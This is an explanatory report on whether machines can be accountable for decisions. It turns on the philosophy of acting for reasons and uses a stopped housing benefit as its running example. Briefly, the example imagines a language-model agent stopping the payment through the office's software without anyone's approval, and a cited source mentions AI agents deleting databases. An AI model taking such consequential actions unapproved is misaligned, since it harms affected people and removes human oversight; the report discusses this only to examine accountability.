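# Accountability and acting for reasons: whether machines can answer for autonomous decisions

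## The argument and the terms it uses

To be accountable for a decision is, roughly, to be someone whom others may call on to answer for it, and whom they may blame or penalise if the answer is poor. They usually expect the answer to give reasons. Computer programs now make, or nearly make, decisions that people used to make about one another, such as who gets a job interview or whose benefit claim succeeds, so philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have been asking whether a machine could ever be accountable in this sense. Much of the dispute depends on an older question in the philosophy of action about what it is to do something for a reason. According to one argument, only a decision-maker that acts for reasons can be accountable, so nobody should leave significant decisions to a machine that does not.

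### A stopped housing benefit

Suppose a family receives housing benefit, a public payment that covers part of the rent. The benefit office writes to them with a date for a review appointment. They miss it because the younger child fell ill that morning and both parents were at the hospital. The rules let the office stop payment when a claimant misses a review without good cause, but they don't define "good cause". Ten days later, the family learns by letter that payment will end this month because they did not attend.

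The same letter could have been produced in four ways. In the first, an official read the file, saw a missed appointment and no message from the family, and decided to stop the payment. In the second, she tossed a coin for each of forty such files and stopped this payment because the coin came up tails. In the third, nobody read the file, and a program checked the attendance box ten days after the appointment and sent the letter because the box was empty. In the fourth, the office used a language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it, and it becomes an agent when people give it tools and permission to use them. The agent went through the file and the old correspondence, wrote a paragraph weighing the case, and stopped the payment through the office's own software without anyone's approval.

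The family can demand quite a lot of the official. They can ask her why she stopped the payment and expect more than the rule quoted back at them. They can also ask whether it occurred to her that people who had never missed a review before might have had a reason, and whether she thought of ringing them. If her answers are bad, they can complain about her, and her manager can tell her to put the thing right. If it comes out that she stopped the payment because she disliked their surname, the letter misled them, even though it was true that they had missed the appointment.

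The people affected by a coin toss can't demand anything of the coin, though the official who tossed it can still answer for having used one. But if they ask why the coin went against them and not their neighbours, there is no reason for anyone to give.

With the program, the family can ask for the rule and the data and work out why the letter went out, probably more exactly than they ever could with the official. They can also ask the people who wrote the rule why they wrote it that way. It is unclear whether there is anything left for them to demand of the program itself. With the agent, they can ask directly why it stopped the payment, and they will get a fluent reply that mentions the missed appointment and perhaps the lack of any message. It is still an open question whether the agent stopped the payment for that reason, or for any reason at all.

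The third version has a real counterpart. Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration used an automated system to process claims for medical, food and cash assistance. According to the court record on Justia, one claimant, Sheila Perdue, alleged that the agency had automatically scheduled her for a telephone interview although it knew of her hearing impairment, and had then refused her benefits for "failure to cooperate". The ACLU, which took the claimants' side, describes letters that gave the same ground to people who might have had to send in twenty or thirty documents and whose claims failed if one was missing. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), as summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services, the state's Supreme Court held that the refusal notices did not explain enough. It also held that the agency may refuse food stamps to an applicant who does fail to cooperate, so it objected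 to the notices and not to the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court had been more explicit about what explanation is required in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that whoever ends a person's welfare payments need not write a full opinion but should state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind it.

### Three kinds of reason

"The reason the payment stopped" can mean several things, and the argument depends on distinguishing them. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) gives the example of someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. The oversleeping explains why he missed it, but it is not a reason *for which* he missed it, because he did not consider it and decide to stay away for that reason. If he goes to see his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, however, the oversleeping is a consideration he acts on.

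The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three roles for reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes that no one acted on. One fact can play more than one of these roles. The fact that a sugar tax would reduce childhood obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might instead introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax.

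There are also cases in which no reason plays more than one of these roles. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it explains why he kills her. There is no normative reason for the killing.

In the benefit case, the hospital visit is a normative reason against stopping the payment, even though nobody in the office knew of it. Some philosophers would restrict normative reasons to what the decision-maker knows or could know, but the term is used more broadly here. The official's motivating reason, if she was honest, is that the family missed the appointment and sent no word. There may also be explanatory reasons she never considered, such as a backlog, a bad night, or a colleague's remark that morning about claimants who don't bother.

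"Motivating reason" is a slightly technical term, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, because it excludes goals, desires and emotions, which motivate people in the everyday sense. The official's irritation is not her motivating reason, though whatever she was irritated *at* may be. To avoid this confusion, Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, prefers "agential reason" for a consideration that someone acts upon. He offers a good test of the difference, which is that we can say the reason for a cow's death was BSE, but can't ordinarily say that the cow's reason for dying was BSE.

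Nobody disputes that the letter went out because the attendance box was empty. Readers will disagree, though, about whether the empty box was *the program's reason* for stopping the payment. In the sense the argument uses, to act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that guides the act, not merely to do what there is reason to do. The program may well have done what there was reason to do, and would have if the family simply couldn't be bothered, but that doesn't show that it acted for a reason. Theories of action differ over what this guidance consists in, and so over which creatures and devices can act for reasons.

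In *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?* (2019), Sandis also argues that no single thing can be what we act on, what moves us and what explains the event. He compares philosophers' all-purpose notion of a reason to a three-in-one shampoo. One can distinguish these roles without accepting that no single thing can fill all three. Sandis adds that the habit of conflating them is bound to corrupt discussions of whether artificial intelligence has reasons, but he leaves that topic for another paper.

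### Answerability, accountability and liability

Answerability means being open to the demand to say why one acted as one did. Someone who is accountable has to answer in this way and also faces blame, sanction or a duty to put things right. Liability means having to bear costs or penalties, and it can fall on someone who made no decision. If a tribunal orders the council to compensate the family for the months it lost, the council's present taxpayers pay for a decision that most of them never heard of.

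People who write about automated decisions use the words in much the same way, though they don't all agree. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count a decision-maker as accountable when it is appropriate to demand that she explain or justify her conduct or, further, when she deserves reprimand or punishment. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, list responsibility, answerability and openness to sanction, and note that there is somewhat less agreement about the last. They also divide answerability into two conditions. One side must be able and willing to reveal the reasons behind a decision, and the other must be entitled to ask for them. This distinction is useful in the benefit case because the family might be fully entitled to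 reasons that no person or machine at the benefits office is able to give.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. "Agent accountability" is what someone owes to whoever gave them a task, as an official owes it to her manager. "Forensic accountability" concerns wrongdoing and blame, and applies whether or not the parties have a contract. An institution can have the first kind and lack the second. Lechterman describes the World Bank as remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A benefit office whose software satisfies every internal audit could be in the same position, because the family is demanding forensic accountability.

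Some authors use "accountable" much more loosely. Lechterman reports the view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. If that is enough, a machine can be accountable whether or not it acts for reasons. Lechterman also reports Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or technological artefact has done. In the vocabulary adopted here, an owner whose dog bites a visitor is only liable, unless she also has to answer for something she did herself, such as leaving the gate open. The argument concerns the stricter notion of accountability, which includes having to answer.

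### Autonomous, delegated, non-trivial

This report uses "decision" broadly, to mean whatever settles which of several options comes about, so the coin and the attendance box both make decisions. If the word implied deliberation, the definition would settle the question about machines before any argument was made.

"Autonomous" also has two meanings, which Kropp and Renner distinguish in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Responsibility*. An autonomous machine can achieve certain goals under uncertainty without human intervention. An autonomous person can govern herself, acting on her own reasons or values rather than under outside coercion. The argument needs the first meaning, the engineers' one. Under the second, an autonomous machine that does not act for reasons would be a contradiction in terms, so there would be no such machines to warn against relying on.

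A decision is delegated when one party lets another make it without checking back. Loi and Spielkamp treat the automation of decisions in general as delegation from a human being, who is capable of accountability, to a system that processes information by rules of computation. In the ideal case, everything the system does serves the person's goal as she intended, and she keeps full responsibility for the result. They think real cases are rarely like that. They also doubt that it matters much whether a decision is "fully automated", because some human agent is always responsible for the automation and because the stakes matter more than the degree of automation. For example, software that only computes a risk score for a criminal court may deserve more attention than software that translates foreign company news without human help.

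A decision is non-trivial when it matters to someone's interests or rights and calls for judgement between competing considerations. Sorting the office's post by district matters little and calls for little judgement. Working out the monthly payment from a published table matters a great deal to the family, but if the table is complete, it takes only arithmetic. Stopping the payment meets both conditions, because the family may lose their home and because somebody, or something, has to decide what good cause is. The fixed-rule program also involves judgement, because the people who wrote it decided in advance that nothing would count as good cause, perhaps without noticing that they were making a judgement.

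### The argument in steps

The argument below is reconstructed from claims that different writers make separately, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

1. To be accountable for a decision is, among other things, to be open to a demand for reasons.
2. The demand is for the reasons on which the decision-maker made the decision.
3. Only what acts for reasons has such reasons to give.
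4. So only what acts for reasons can be accountable for a decision.
5. Only a decision-maker that is accountable for a non-trivial decision should make it.
6. So people should not leave non-trivial decisions to a machine that does not act for reasons.

The first step is roughly the definition of accountability given above. The second narrows it, because the family wants to know the reasons the official actually acted on, not just considerations that would have supported her decision. O'Brien (2021) reports that many philosophers accept a similar view, that a person answers for an action by citing the reasons that seemed to her to favour it. The third step applies the distinction between motivating reasons and the other two kinds. The fourth step then follows if being open to a demand requires being able to meet it. Someone who thinks a thing can owe an answer it could never give will reject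 this inference.

Unlike the steps before it, step 5 is a claim about how people ought to arrange their affairs. It requires the decision-maker itself to be accountable, so having an accountable minister or software supplier in the background would not be enough. This requirement connects the argument to the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Step 6 is conditional and leaves open whether any machine acts for reasons. It does not rule out using a machine to look things up, do sums or draft a recommendation that an official then considers on its merits.

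Sandis states more briefly why the question matters. He points out that there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and that we can find them by learning how it was programmed and what its surroundings were like. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. He thinks this matters because, if machines are going to take weighty decisions on our behalf and without our help, "it is important that these are made for reasons". He infers the need for reasons directly from the importance of the decisions. Steps 1 to 4 of the reconstruction explain that need through accountability, but his sentence does not make that argument. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino make a related claim that ethical decision-making requires decisions to be explainable with reasons. Their claim appears weaker, because someone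 could explain a decision with excellent reasons that played no part in it.

Sandis made a conditional point about what machines are going to do. Five years later, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write about AI agents that are already deleting databases, advising patients and producing legal documents. They say the central question has shifted from whether such systems are ready for consequential decisions to who is accountable when they get them wrong.

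The six-step argument sets only a minimum requirement. A machine that acted for reasons would meet it but could still be unfit to decide about anyone's rent, because reasons can be bad. Othello acted for a bad reason, and so did the official in the version where she disliked the family's surname.

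## What it is to act for a reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. In a common retelling, he always gives correct change because word gets round about shopkeepers who cheat, and he wants people to keep coming. Another reason to give the child her change is that the money is hers. The shopkeeper knows this and gives her the correct change, but he doesn't do it *for* that reason.

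Kant used the case to make a point about moral worth, but it also shows that someone can know of a reason and do what it supports even though the reason has nothing to do with the act. According to step 3 of the argument, only what acts for reasons has the right kind of reasons to give, so it matters what is missing in this case. Philosophers have proposed several quite different accounts of what that is.

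### Beliefs and desires as causes

The best-known answer comes from Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). His definition of a "primary reason", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action has that property. Someone acts for a reason when such a pair causes the act in the right way. The shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to keep his customers and believes that correct change will keep them. He may also have a mild wish to be fair and believe that correct change is fair, but these do not cause him to give it. If he stopped believing that cheating would lose him customers, perhaps because the child was a tourist leaving that afternoon, he would short-change her.

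Some philosophers think that reasons need not be causes. Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying an act settles the person's reason for it, whether or not that intention caused the act. On this view, the shopkeeper acts for the sake of his trade because he intends to protect it by handing over the coins. But he could have two such intentions, one about trade and one about fairness, when only the one about trade keeps him honest. The natural way to find out which one matters is to ask what he would do without each of them, and that is very close to asking about causes.

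Davidson himself described the hardest case for his account. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes Davidson as saying that this belief and desire could "so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold", although he never chose to. They would then have caused the act they support, but he would not have let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

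Bill Brewer retells the story with a woman as the climber. He says her grip loosens because she has this belief and desire, but not because they *give her a reason* to let go. A thought about spiders might have had the same effect if it had frightened her as much.

One way to repair the account is to require finer control. A climber who let go on purpose would have waited if she had noticed that her partner was about to reach a ledge, whereas a shaking hand would have slipped at the same moment anyway. Harry Frankfurt made this kind of control central to action and called it guidance. His example is a driver who coasts downhill without touching the pedals. The driver is still in charge of the car because he is ready to brake or steer if necessary.

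This idea has proved hard to turn into a formula that excludes every deviant case, and *On deviant causal chains* denies in its subtitle that a general criterion is needed. That may be right, since people can often tell that a hand slipped without a theory of slipping. But a theory of acting for reasons has to allow for the difference between a thought that guides an act and one that merely triggers it.

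### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe says that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The sense matters because we can also ask why a bridge collapsed. Pamela Hieronymi, quoted on this point in O'Brien's *Answerability Without Reasons* (2021), takes the question to be a request for the person's own reasons.

Some answers reject the question. The unnerved climber can say that he didn't mean to let go, and someone humming in a library can say that she hadn't noticed she was humming. But "No particular reason" does not reject it. Anscombe compares this with answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket, which is a good answer. So people can act intentionally without acting for a reason, as when they doodle in a meeting.

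Anscombe's question distinguishes the shopkeeper from the climber without a formula about causal chains, but it is less useful for creatures that can't reply. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency*, a Cambridge thesis, tries to adapt her account so that animal action falls between the growth of a plant and the self-conscious action of an adult human. Adapting it this way requires identifying what in an animal's behaviour could take the place of an answer.

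### The rain and the belief that it is raining

Suppose someone takes an umbrella because it is raining. Davidson would cite her desire to stay dry and her belief that it is raining. Jonathan Dancy thinks her reason is simply that it is raining. Chevarie-Cossette, in *Agir et expliquer*, explains the view's appeal by noting that people deciding whether to take an umbrella look at the sky, not at themselves. Maria Alvarez, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reasons for action, also holds that the reasons people act on are considerations, not states of mind.

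Dancy's main argument is that it must be possible to act for a good reason. A good reason for taking an umbrella is a fact, such as that it is raining. If people acted only on mental states, no one could act on such a fact, so no one could act for a good reason. A defender of Davidson can reply that acting for a good reason requires only a belief whose *content* is a good reason. Dancy considers this reply, and Alvarez, in her encyclopedia entry, doubts that it succeeds. If the reason is the content, the defender has given up the view that reasons are mental states, because a content isn't one. If the reason is still the belief itself, it remains unclear how anyone could act for a good reason.

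His own view runs into difficulty when people are mistaken. Chevarie-Cossette imagines a man called Gaston who makes macarons because his friends will love them, not knowing that his friends are vegan. If his reason is that they will love the macarons, his reason is false, and it seems that a falsehood can't explain why anything happened. Dancy at first accepted that it could but later withdrew the claim. Alvarez says instead that Gaston has only an *apparent* reason, which he treats as a reason though it isn't one. Sandis accepts that Gaston's reason is false but denies that the reasons on which people act explain their actions. Chevarie-Cossette finds this puzzling because it is hard to see why anyone should care what these reasons are if they explain nothing.

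This dispute is partly about words, and everyone agrees on the facts about Gaston. Even on Dancy's view, a mindless thing can't easily act for reasons. The reason itself may lie outside the mind, but the agent has to be aware of it somehow, because the rain can't guide someone who has no idea that it is raining.

John Hyman thinks a fact guides people only if they *know* it, which requires more than awareness. Suppose a careless clerk at the benefit office filled in the attendance boxes at random and happened to leave the family's box empty. The official then believes, correctly, that the family missed the appointment, but she doesn't know it. On Hyman's view, the fact that they missed it did not guide her, because her belief was true only by coincidence.

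Dustin Locke objects to the knowledge requirement with an example. A man driving through countryside full of barn façades happens to see the only real barn. Most philosophers would say he doesn't know it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a façade. Locke thinks the man can still drive towards it guided by the fact that there is a barn there. Whoever is right about guidance by facts, the knowledge requirement seems too strict for deciding what to ask the official. She stopped the payment on the ground that the family missed the appointment, and that was still her ground even though the clerk was careless.

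### Whether the agent must see the point

A harder question is whether the agent must also take the consideration to *favour* the act. In *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*, Niederl draws two conditions from the recent literature: someone acts for a reason if a consideration appears to her to favour what she does and she acts in the light of it. Alvarez also requires a capacity for "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", that is, thinking about what is right or good to do.

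The requirement that people take their reasons to favour what they do is easy to overstate. Few people who run out of a burning building think to themselves that the fire favours leaving. Niederl and Virányi (2026) point out in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* that even Paul Boghossian, who defends a strong requirement of this kind, admits that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring. If the requirement means that people must silently comment on their reasons, most of what anyone does will not count as acting for a reason.

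Other philosophers appeal to a competence instead of the comment. Roughly, they hold that someone acts for a reason when her act draws on a reliable ability to do what reasons of that kind support. Susanne Mantel defends a "competence account" of acting for a normative reason, and Errol Lord describes the competence as a kind of know-how. Hyman's view is partly similar, since he takes knowledge to be an ability to be guided by facts.

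Suppose the official at the benefit office has worked there for twenty years. She reads the family's file, feels that something is off, and rings them instead of stopping the payment. The family's years of perfect attendance before this one missed appointment prompted the call, but she might not be able to say so if asked. On a competence account, she could still have rung them for that reason. If acting for a reason requires her to have seen the attendance record *as* counting in favour of a phone call, it is much less clear that she did.

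Competence accounts need to explain how a competence differs from a merely reliable tendency to do the right thing. The shopkeeper reliably gives correct change, but he presumably lacks the relevant competence because he would stop being fair as soon as fairness stopped being profitable. So someone with the competence must respond to the reason itself, not to something that usually accompanies it. Following Kurt Sylvan, Niederl and Virányi hold that seeing a reason as favouring an act just is being competently attracted to doing what the reason favours, which makes the two views closer than they look.

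Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* distinguishes the capacity to deliberate and act on the result from the capacity to identify reasons and respond to them *as* reasons. Many theorists think the two are so closely connected that practical reasoning always involves seeing one's conclusion as justified. Silverstein looks for ways to resist this view. If he is right, something could work out what to do, and do it, without ever treating anything as a justification.

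### A reflex, a habit and a return of serve

When a doctor taps someone's knee, the leg kicks. The tap explains the kick, and the reflex may even be good to have, but the patient does not kick *because of a consideration*. A correct account of acting for a reason must therefore exclude the kick. Davidson's account excludes it because no belief or desire causes it. Anscombe's question does not apply to it either, and the patient has no competence in kicking for reasons.

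Habits are less simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jess, who goes to the hospital. We might explain her visit by saying that she always goes on Tuesdays or that her father is in intensive care. Only her father's condition is a reason from her own point of view. But both explanations could be true of one visit, since people form habits around things they have reason to do. It is easier to tell whether she is acting out of habit once the reason goes away. If Jess's father comes home on Monday and she finds herself in the hospital car park on Tuesday, she went out of habit. If she stays at home with him, her earlier visits were probably not *just* a habit, even if she had long since stopped thinking about why she went.

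A fast serve in tennis reaches the receiver in about half a second, which leaves no time to deliberate. She moves to her left because the ball is going to her left, and she would have moved right if it had gone right. A competence account explains this case well, and Davidson's account can explain it too if beliefs and desires needn't come with conscious thoughts. Afterwards, she can easily answer Anscombe's question by saying that the serve was going wide.

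In her work on skill, O'Brien distinguishes reasons from "practical standards", which are what someone must do to carry out a decision already made. Someone making tea has to boil the water, but she doesn't treat boiling it as a reason to make tea. This distinction suggests that some questions about the return are not about reasons. A coach who asks the player why she took the racket back so far may want to know how she was trying to hit the ball, not why she wanted to return it. A person can fall short by ignoring a reason or by carrying out the action badly. So the direction of the serve can be a reason on which the player acts, even though much of what shapes her stroke isn't a reason for or against anything.

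### The dog and the bone

A dog watches its owner bury a bone by the fence, and later goes to the fence and digs. If it had seen the owner bury the bone under the apple tree, it would have dug there. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock thinks that animals can act for reasons in such cases. Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt report in *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, a collection of essays on Glock's work, that he takes reasons to be what an agent believes or desires, not the believing or desiring. The dog's reason might then be that the bone is by the fence. It can act on that without thinking about its own beliefs. Keil notes in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that Glock's claim about animals depends on this view of reasons.

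Alvarez shares this view of reasons but denies that it supports Glock's conclusion about the dog. Her chapter in the same collection makes two objections. The first is that we can explain the behaviour without crediting animals with awareness of facts. The dog may smell a good place to dig without being aware *that* there is a bone there. The second is that Glock underestimates the complexity of the capacities his own explanation would require.

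Glock and Alvarez disagree partly because they count different things as reasons. Glock includes an agent's goals, and the dog certainly seems to have the goal of getting the bone. Alvarez uses "motivating reason" in a narrower sense that excludes goals. On Glock's usage, showing that an animal acts for reasons takes little more than showing that it pursues something. But Alvarez also has a substantial point about whether a dog can grasp a fact, and choosing a definition of "reason" won't settle it.

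According to *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl, 2021), Glock denies that creatures without language can conceptualise reasons *as reasons*. Niederl argues that they can, by Glock's own criteria for having a concept. In his talk about the chicken, he also tries to show that acting for a reason requires less than Alvarez thinks. Alvarez holds that appreciating a favouring relation means grasping facts, and that most animals cannot do this because facts have the structure of a sentence. Niederl replies that we can treat reasons as states of affairs, which are less finely divided than the facts that sentences state. A dog might be sensitive to the bone's being by the fence without having anything in its head that corresponds to the words.

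He also appeals to work by Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó, who argue that some animals respond to evidence *about* their evidence. Suppose Amy tells you it will rain, and you then learn that she is unreliable. This weakens the support her word gave for rain, without showing that it will stay dry. To respond properly, you have to be sensitive to how strongly her word supports a belief, and so, they argue, to favouring relations as such.

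In one of their experimental examples, a person at first pointed dogs to whichever of two containers held food. She then sometimes pointed to the empty one, before becoming reliable again. In this last phase the dogs tended not to follow her pointing, but they did follow a new person's. This looks as though the dogs had concluded that *she* couldn't be trusted. In another experiment, lenses made a small grape look larger than a big one, and chimpanzees learned to choose the smaller-looking grape.

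Niederl and Virányi are sympathetic, but they don't think these studies support the conclusion. The dogs had gone to the empty container, so they may simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. The chimpanzees had picked the bigger-looking grape a few times and ended up with the smaller one, which is enough to teach them a simple rule. In both cases, the experience that was supposed to teach the animal about its evidence could also have trained the behaviour directly. This weakens the support Niederl had drawn from Melis and Monsó in his talk. The results fit both explanations, though, so the animals may still be responding to reasons as reasons.

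Niederl and Virányi propose a better experiment, in which an animal can reach food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. The opaque tunnel is better only when a competitor is watching. If the animal has learned about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, and picks the opaque tunnel the first time a competitor is there, an old association is a much less likely explanation. This result would show that the animal is sensitive to how one fact changes the importance of another. Alvarez might still ask whether the animal was thinking about what it had reason to do.

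### Reasons for smoke detectors

Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that normative reasons extend well beyond animals, though most philosophers think only agents can have reasons to do things. He claims there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound its alarm when exposed to smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. He thinks this is an especially serious problem for theories that explain normative reasons through the standards of good practical reasoning, presumably because a smoke detector doesn't reason at all.

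An obvious reply is that the reasons are really ours. People have reason to want detectors that go off when there is smoke, and to build them that way, and talk of reasons *for the detector* may be shorthand for this. This is harder to say about the flytrap, which nobody built. But even if Watkins is right, it doesn't follow that the detector or the flytrap *acts* for a reason. As the shopkeeper example shows, someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On Watkins's view the detector has a normative reason, but to act for that reason it would also have to be guided by it.

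Bernard Williams held that someone has a normative reason to do something only if it is possible for them to do it for that reason, as Sinclair (2016) explains in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting for those Reasons*. Anyone who accepted both Williams's view and Watkins's would have to say that a detector can sound its alarm *for the reason* that there is smoke. That seems to be good grounds for rejecting one of the views, rather than for thinking that detectors act for reasons.

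Kohler (2021), writing about Christine Korsgaard's view of agency, says that plants, animals and artefacts all have parts that serve purposes, but only in animals does a representation of the world guide movement. The detector does respond to smoke, and some philosophers would say that its circuit represents smoke too, but the circuit can do only one thing with this information. The dog can give up digging because it isn't hungry or because a bigger dog has arrived, and it can go round the shed if something blocks the direct path to the fence. It combines what it has learned about the bone with other things it has learned and with what it wants, which the detector cannot do with its information about smoke.

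### A modest test and a demanding test

These disputes leave room for a weaker and a stronger notion of acting for a reason, and it is useful to have a test for each. According to the **modest test**, something acts for a given consideration if:

- it represents the consideration;
- the consideration, so represented, guides what it does; and
- it would have acted differently if the consideration had been different.

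The **demanding test** requires all of this, and also that:

- it treats the consideration as favouring the act; and
- it can assess the consideration, for example by asking whether it is true or whether something else outweighs it.

Each part of the modest test excludes cases that the others might let in. The smoke detector would have behaved differently without smoke, but it fails if it doesn't represent the smoke or if the smoke merely triggers it. The climber thinks that letting go would save him, and he would have held on without that thought, but he fails because the thought doesn't guide his hand. A dog that keeps digging by the fence because it didn't see its owner move the bone still passes, since nothing changed as far as the dog could tell. Othello passes for the same reason, although the infidelity he acts on never happened.

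The last condition of the modest test needs care when there is more than one reason. Suppose the official stopped the payment because the family missed the appointment, but she also disliked their surname and would have found another pretext if they had attended. She may still have acted on the missed appointment, even though she would have stopped the payment anyway. To see whether she did, we have to ask what she would have done if the family had attended and she had not disliked their surname.

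The tennis player passes the demanding test if she can think about the serve afterwards and decide that she should have expected it to go down the middle. The test doesn't require an agent to use the word "favour" or to assess every consideration before acting on it. On most views the dog passes the modest test, though Alvarez would deny that the dog represents a fact. The tunnel experiment might begin to show whether any dog passes the demanding one. Alvarez would also say that only the demanding test captures acting for a reason in the strict sense.

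Neither test depends on what the agent is made of, so we can apply both to a machine. Each test assesses one act at a time, and neither measures what theorists of responsibility call moderate reasons-responsiveness, a capacity that shows up across many situations. The result for an agent also depends on which consideration we ask about. Kant's shopkeeper passes both tests with respect to his trade but fails even the modest one with respect to fairness, although he knows whose money it is.

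## Why holding someone to account means asking for reasons

According to step 1 of the argument, being accountable for a decision includes being open to a demand for reasons. Step 1 needs a defence even though the definition of accountability given earlier already includes answerability, because a critic could say that the definition joins two things that people could have separately. A society might blame people, fine them and make them repair the damage without ever asking why they did it. A defence of step 1 has to show that such a society would lack something essential to holding people to account.

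The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that, for the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, blaming someone means judging their behaviour negatively while assuming they would have refrained if they had had a motive to. A penalty supplies that motive for next time. On this view, a benefit office could correct a careless official by docking her pay, without hearing from her. R. Jay Wallace objects that Smart leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a person for a wrong they have already done. Someone who cares only about good results will consider blaming anyone a penalty might influence, and may even have grounds for blaming a person they know to be innocent.

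### A trodden hand

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) is about the attitude that Wallace has in mind. Strawson asked whether blame would still make sense if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything people do. He thought that those who defend blame by its good effects had given "not even the right sort of basis" for it, so he looked for a better one in what people feel when others hurt them.

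If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt. But you will feel a kind of resentment at the contempt that you won't feel at the slip. Strawson concludes that resentment is a reaction to the attitude an act shows, not just to the injury. People demand some goodwill or regard from one another, and they resent it when someone seems to flout that demand. Indignation is the same reaction on behalf of somebody else.

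Strawson's list of excuses suggests that resentment is closely connected to asking for reasons, though he does not say that resentment is itself a request for them. "It was the only way" offers a reason good enough to justify the injury. "He hadn't realized" means that he did not knowingly disregard the injured person's hand, and "He was pushed" means that he wasn't acting for any reason at all. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, sums up such cases with a slogan she calls imperfect, "the will was not ill". To find out whether the will was ill, one usually has to find out what reasons the person acted on. So the family who lost their housing benefit would care whether the official had thought they weren't bothering or had disliked their surname, although they would lose the same benefit either way.

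If someone says "He's only a child", the injured person stops resenting the act, but she also stops demanding the full regard she would ordinarily expect from others, and starts to think about training or treatment. Philosophers now call this an exemption, to distinguish it from an excuse such as having slipped. Strawson calls the resulting attitude "objective", and he says of anyone we regard wholly in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He adds that you can't reason with him either, though you may pretend to. On this view, we cannot exchange reasons with people whom we merely manage. If we fined and dismissed people without ever asking them why they acted as they did, we would be taking the same objective attitude to everyone that we take to the child.

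This describes how people behave, and some critics think it can't show whether they are right to behave that way. A community might resent the wrong people, or resent people for the wrong things. The description also includes resentment at sheer indifference. Someone can resent a man who never gave her a thought, and he may not have acted on any consideration about her.

### Open to a demand for justification

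T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) inspired a group of theories that make the demand for reasons explicit. Smith (2012) defends one of them in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She holds that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it, and that blame always includes such a demand, at least implicitly. This is meant to explain why no one is morally responsible for their height or heartbeat. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for an explanation, not a justification, because being short doesn't reflect anyone's judgement about what there is reason to do.

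On Hieronymi's view, asking someone for reasons makes sense when she intends to do something, because she has then settled for herself the question of whether to do it, and other people can ask which considerations settled it. The official who stopped the payment had settled whether the family should go on receiving it. An empty attendance box can also determine that a payment stops, but a box can't consider whether the payment should stop.

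Smith supports her view with the example of someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting his friend Bill in hospital after a terrible accident. When she learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, she takes the word back. Smith thinks she does so because Joe no longer seems answerable for staying away. If so, people who criticize someone's character assume that he could be asked for a reply, even when they don't ask for one. The example is not conclusive, since the critic may instead have taken the word back because she thought Joe was unable to make himself go. But it suggests that people withdraw moral criticism once they stop thinking of someone as able to justify himself.

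Not everyone in this tradition still thinks that blame is a demand. Smith reports that Scanlon, in his later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), moved away from tying moral appraisal to any demand for justification, even an implicit one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coleen Macnamara argues that blame is better understood as recognising the moral significance of what someone did and calling on them to recognise it too. This account would suit praise better, since it is hard to see what we demand of someone by thanking her. But it would not weaken step 1 much. To recognise that it was wrong to stop the payment, a person has to grasp what counted against stopping it, so the call still addresses someone who can appreciate reasons.

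### Moves in a conversation

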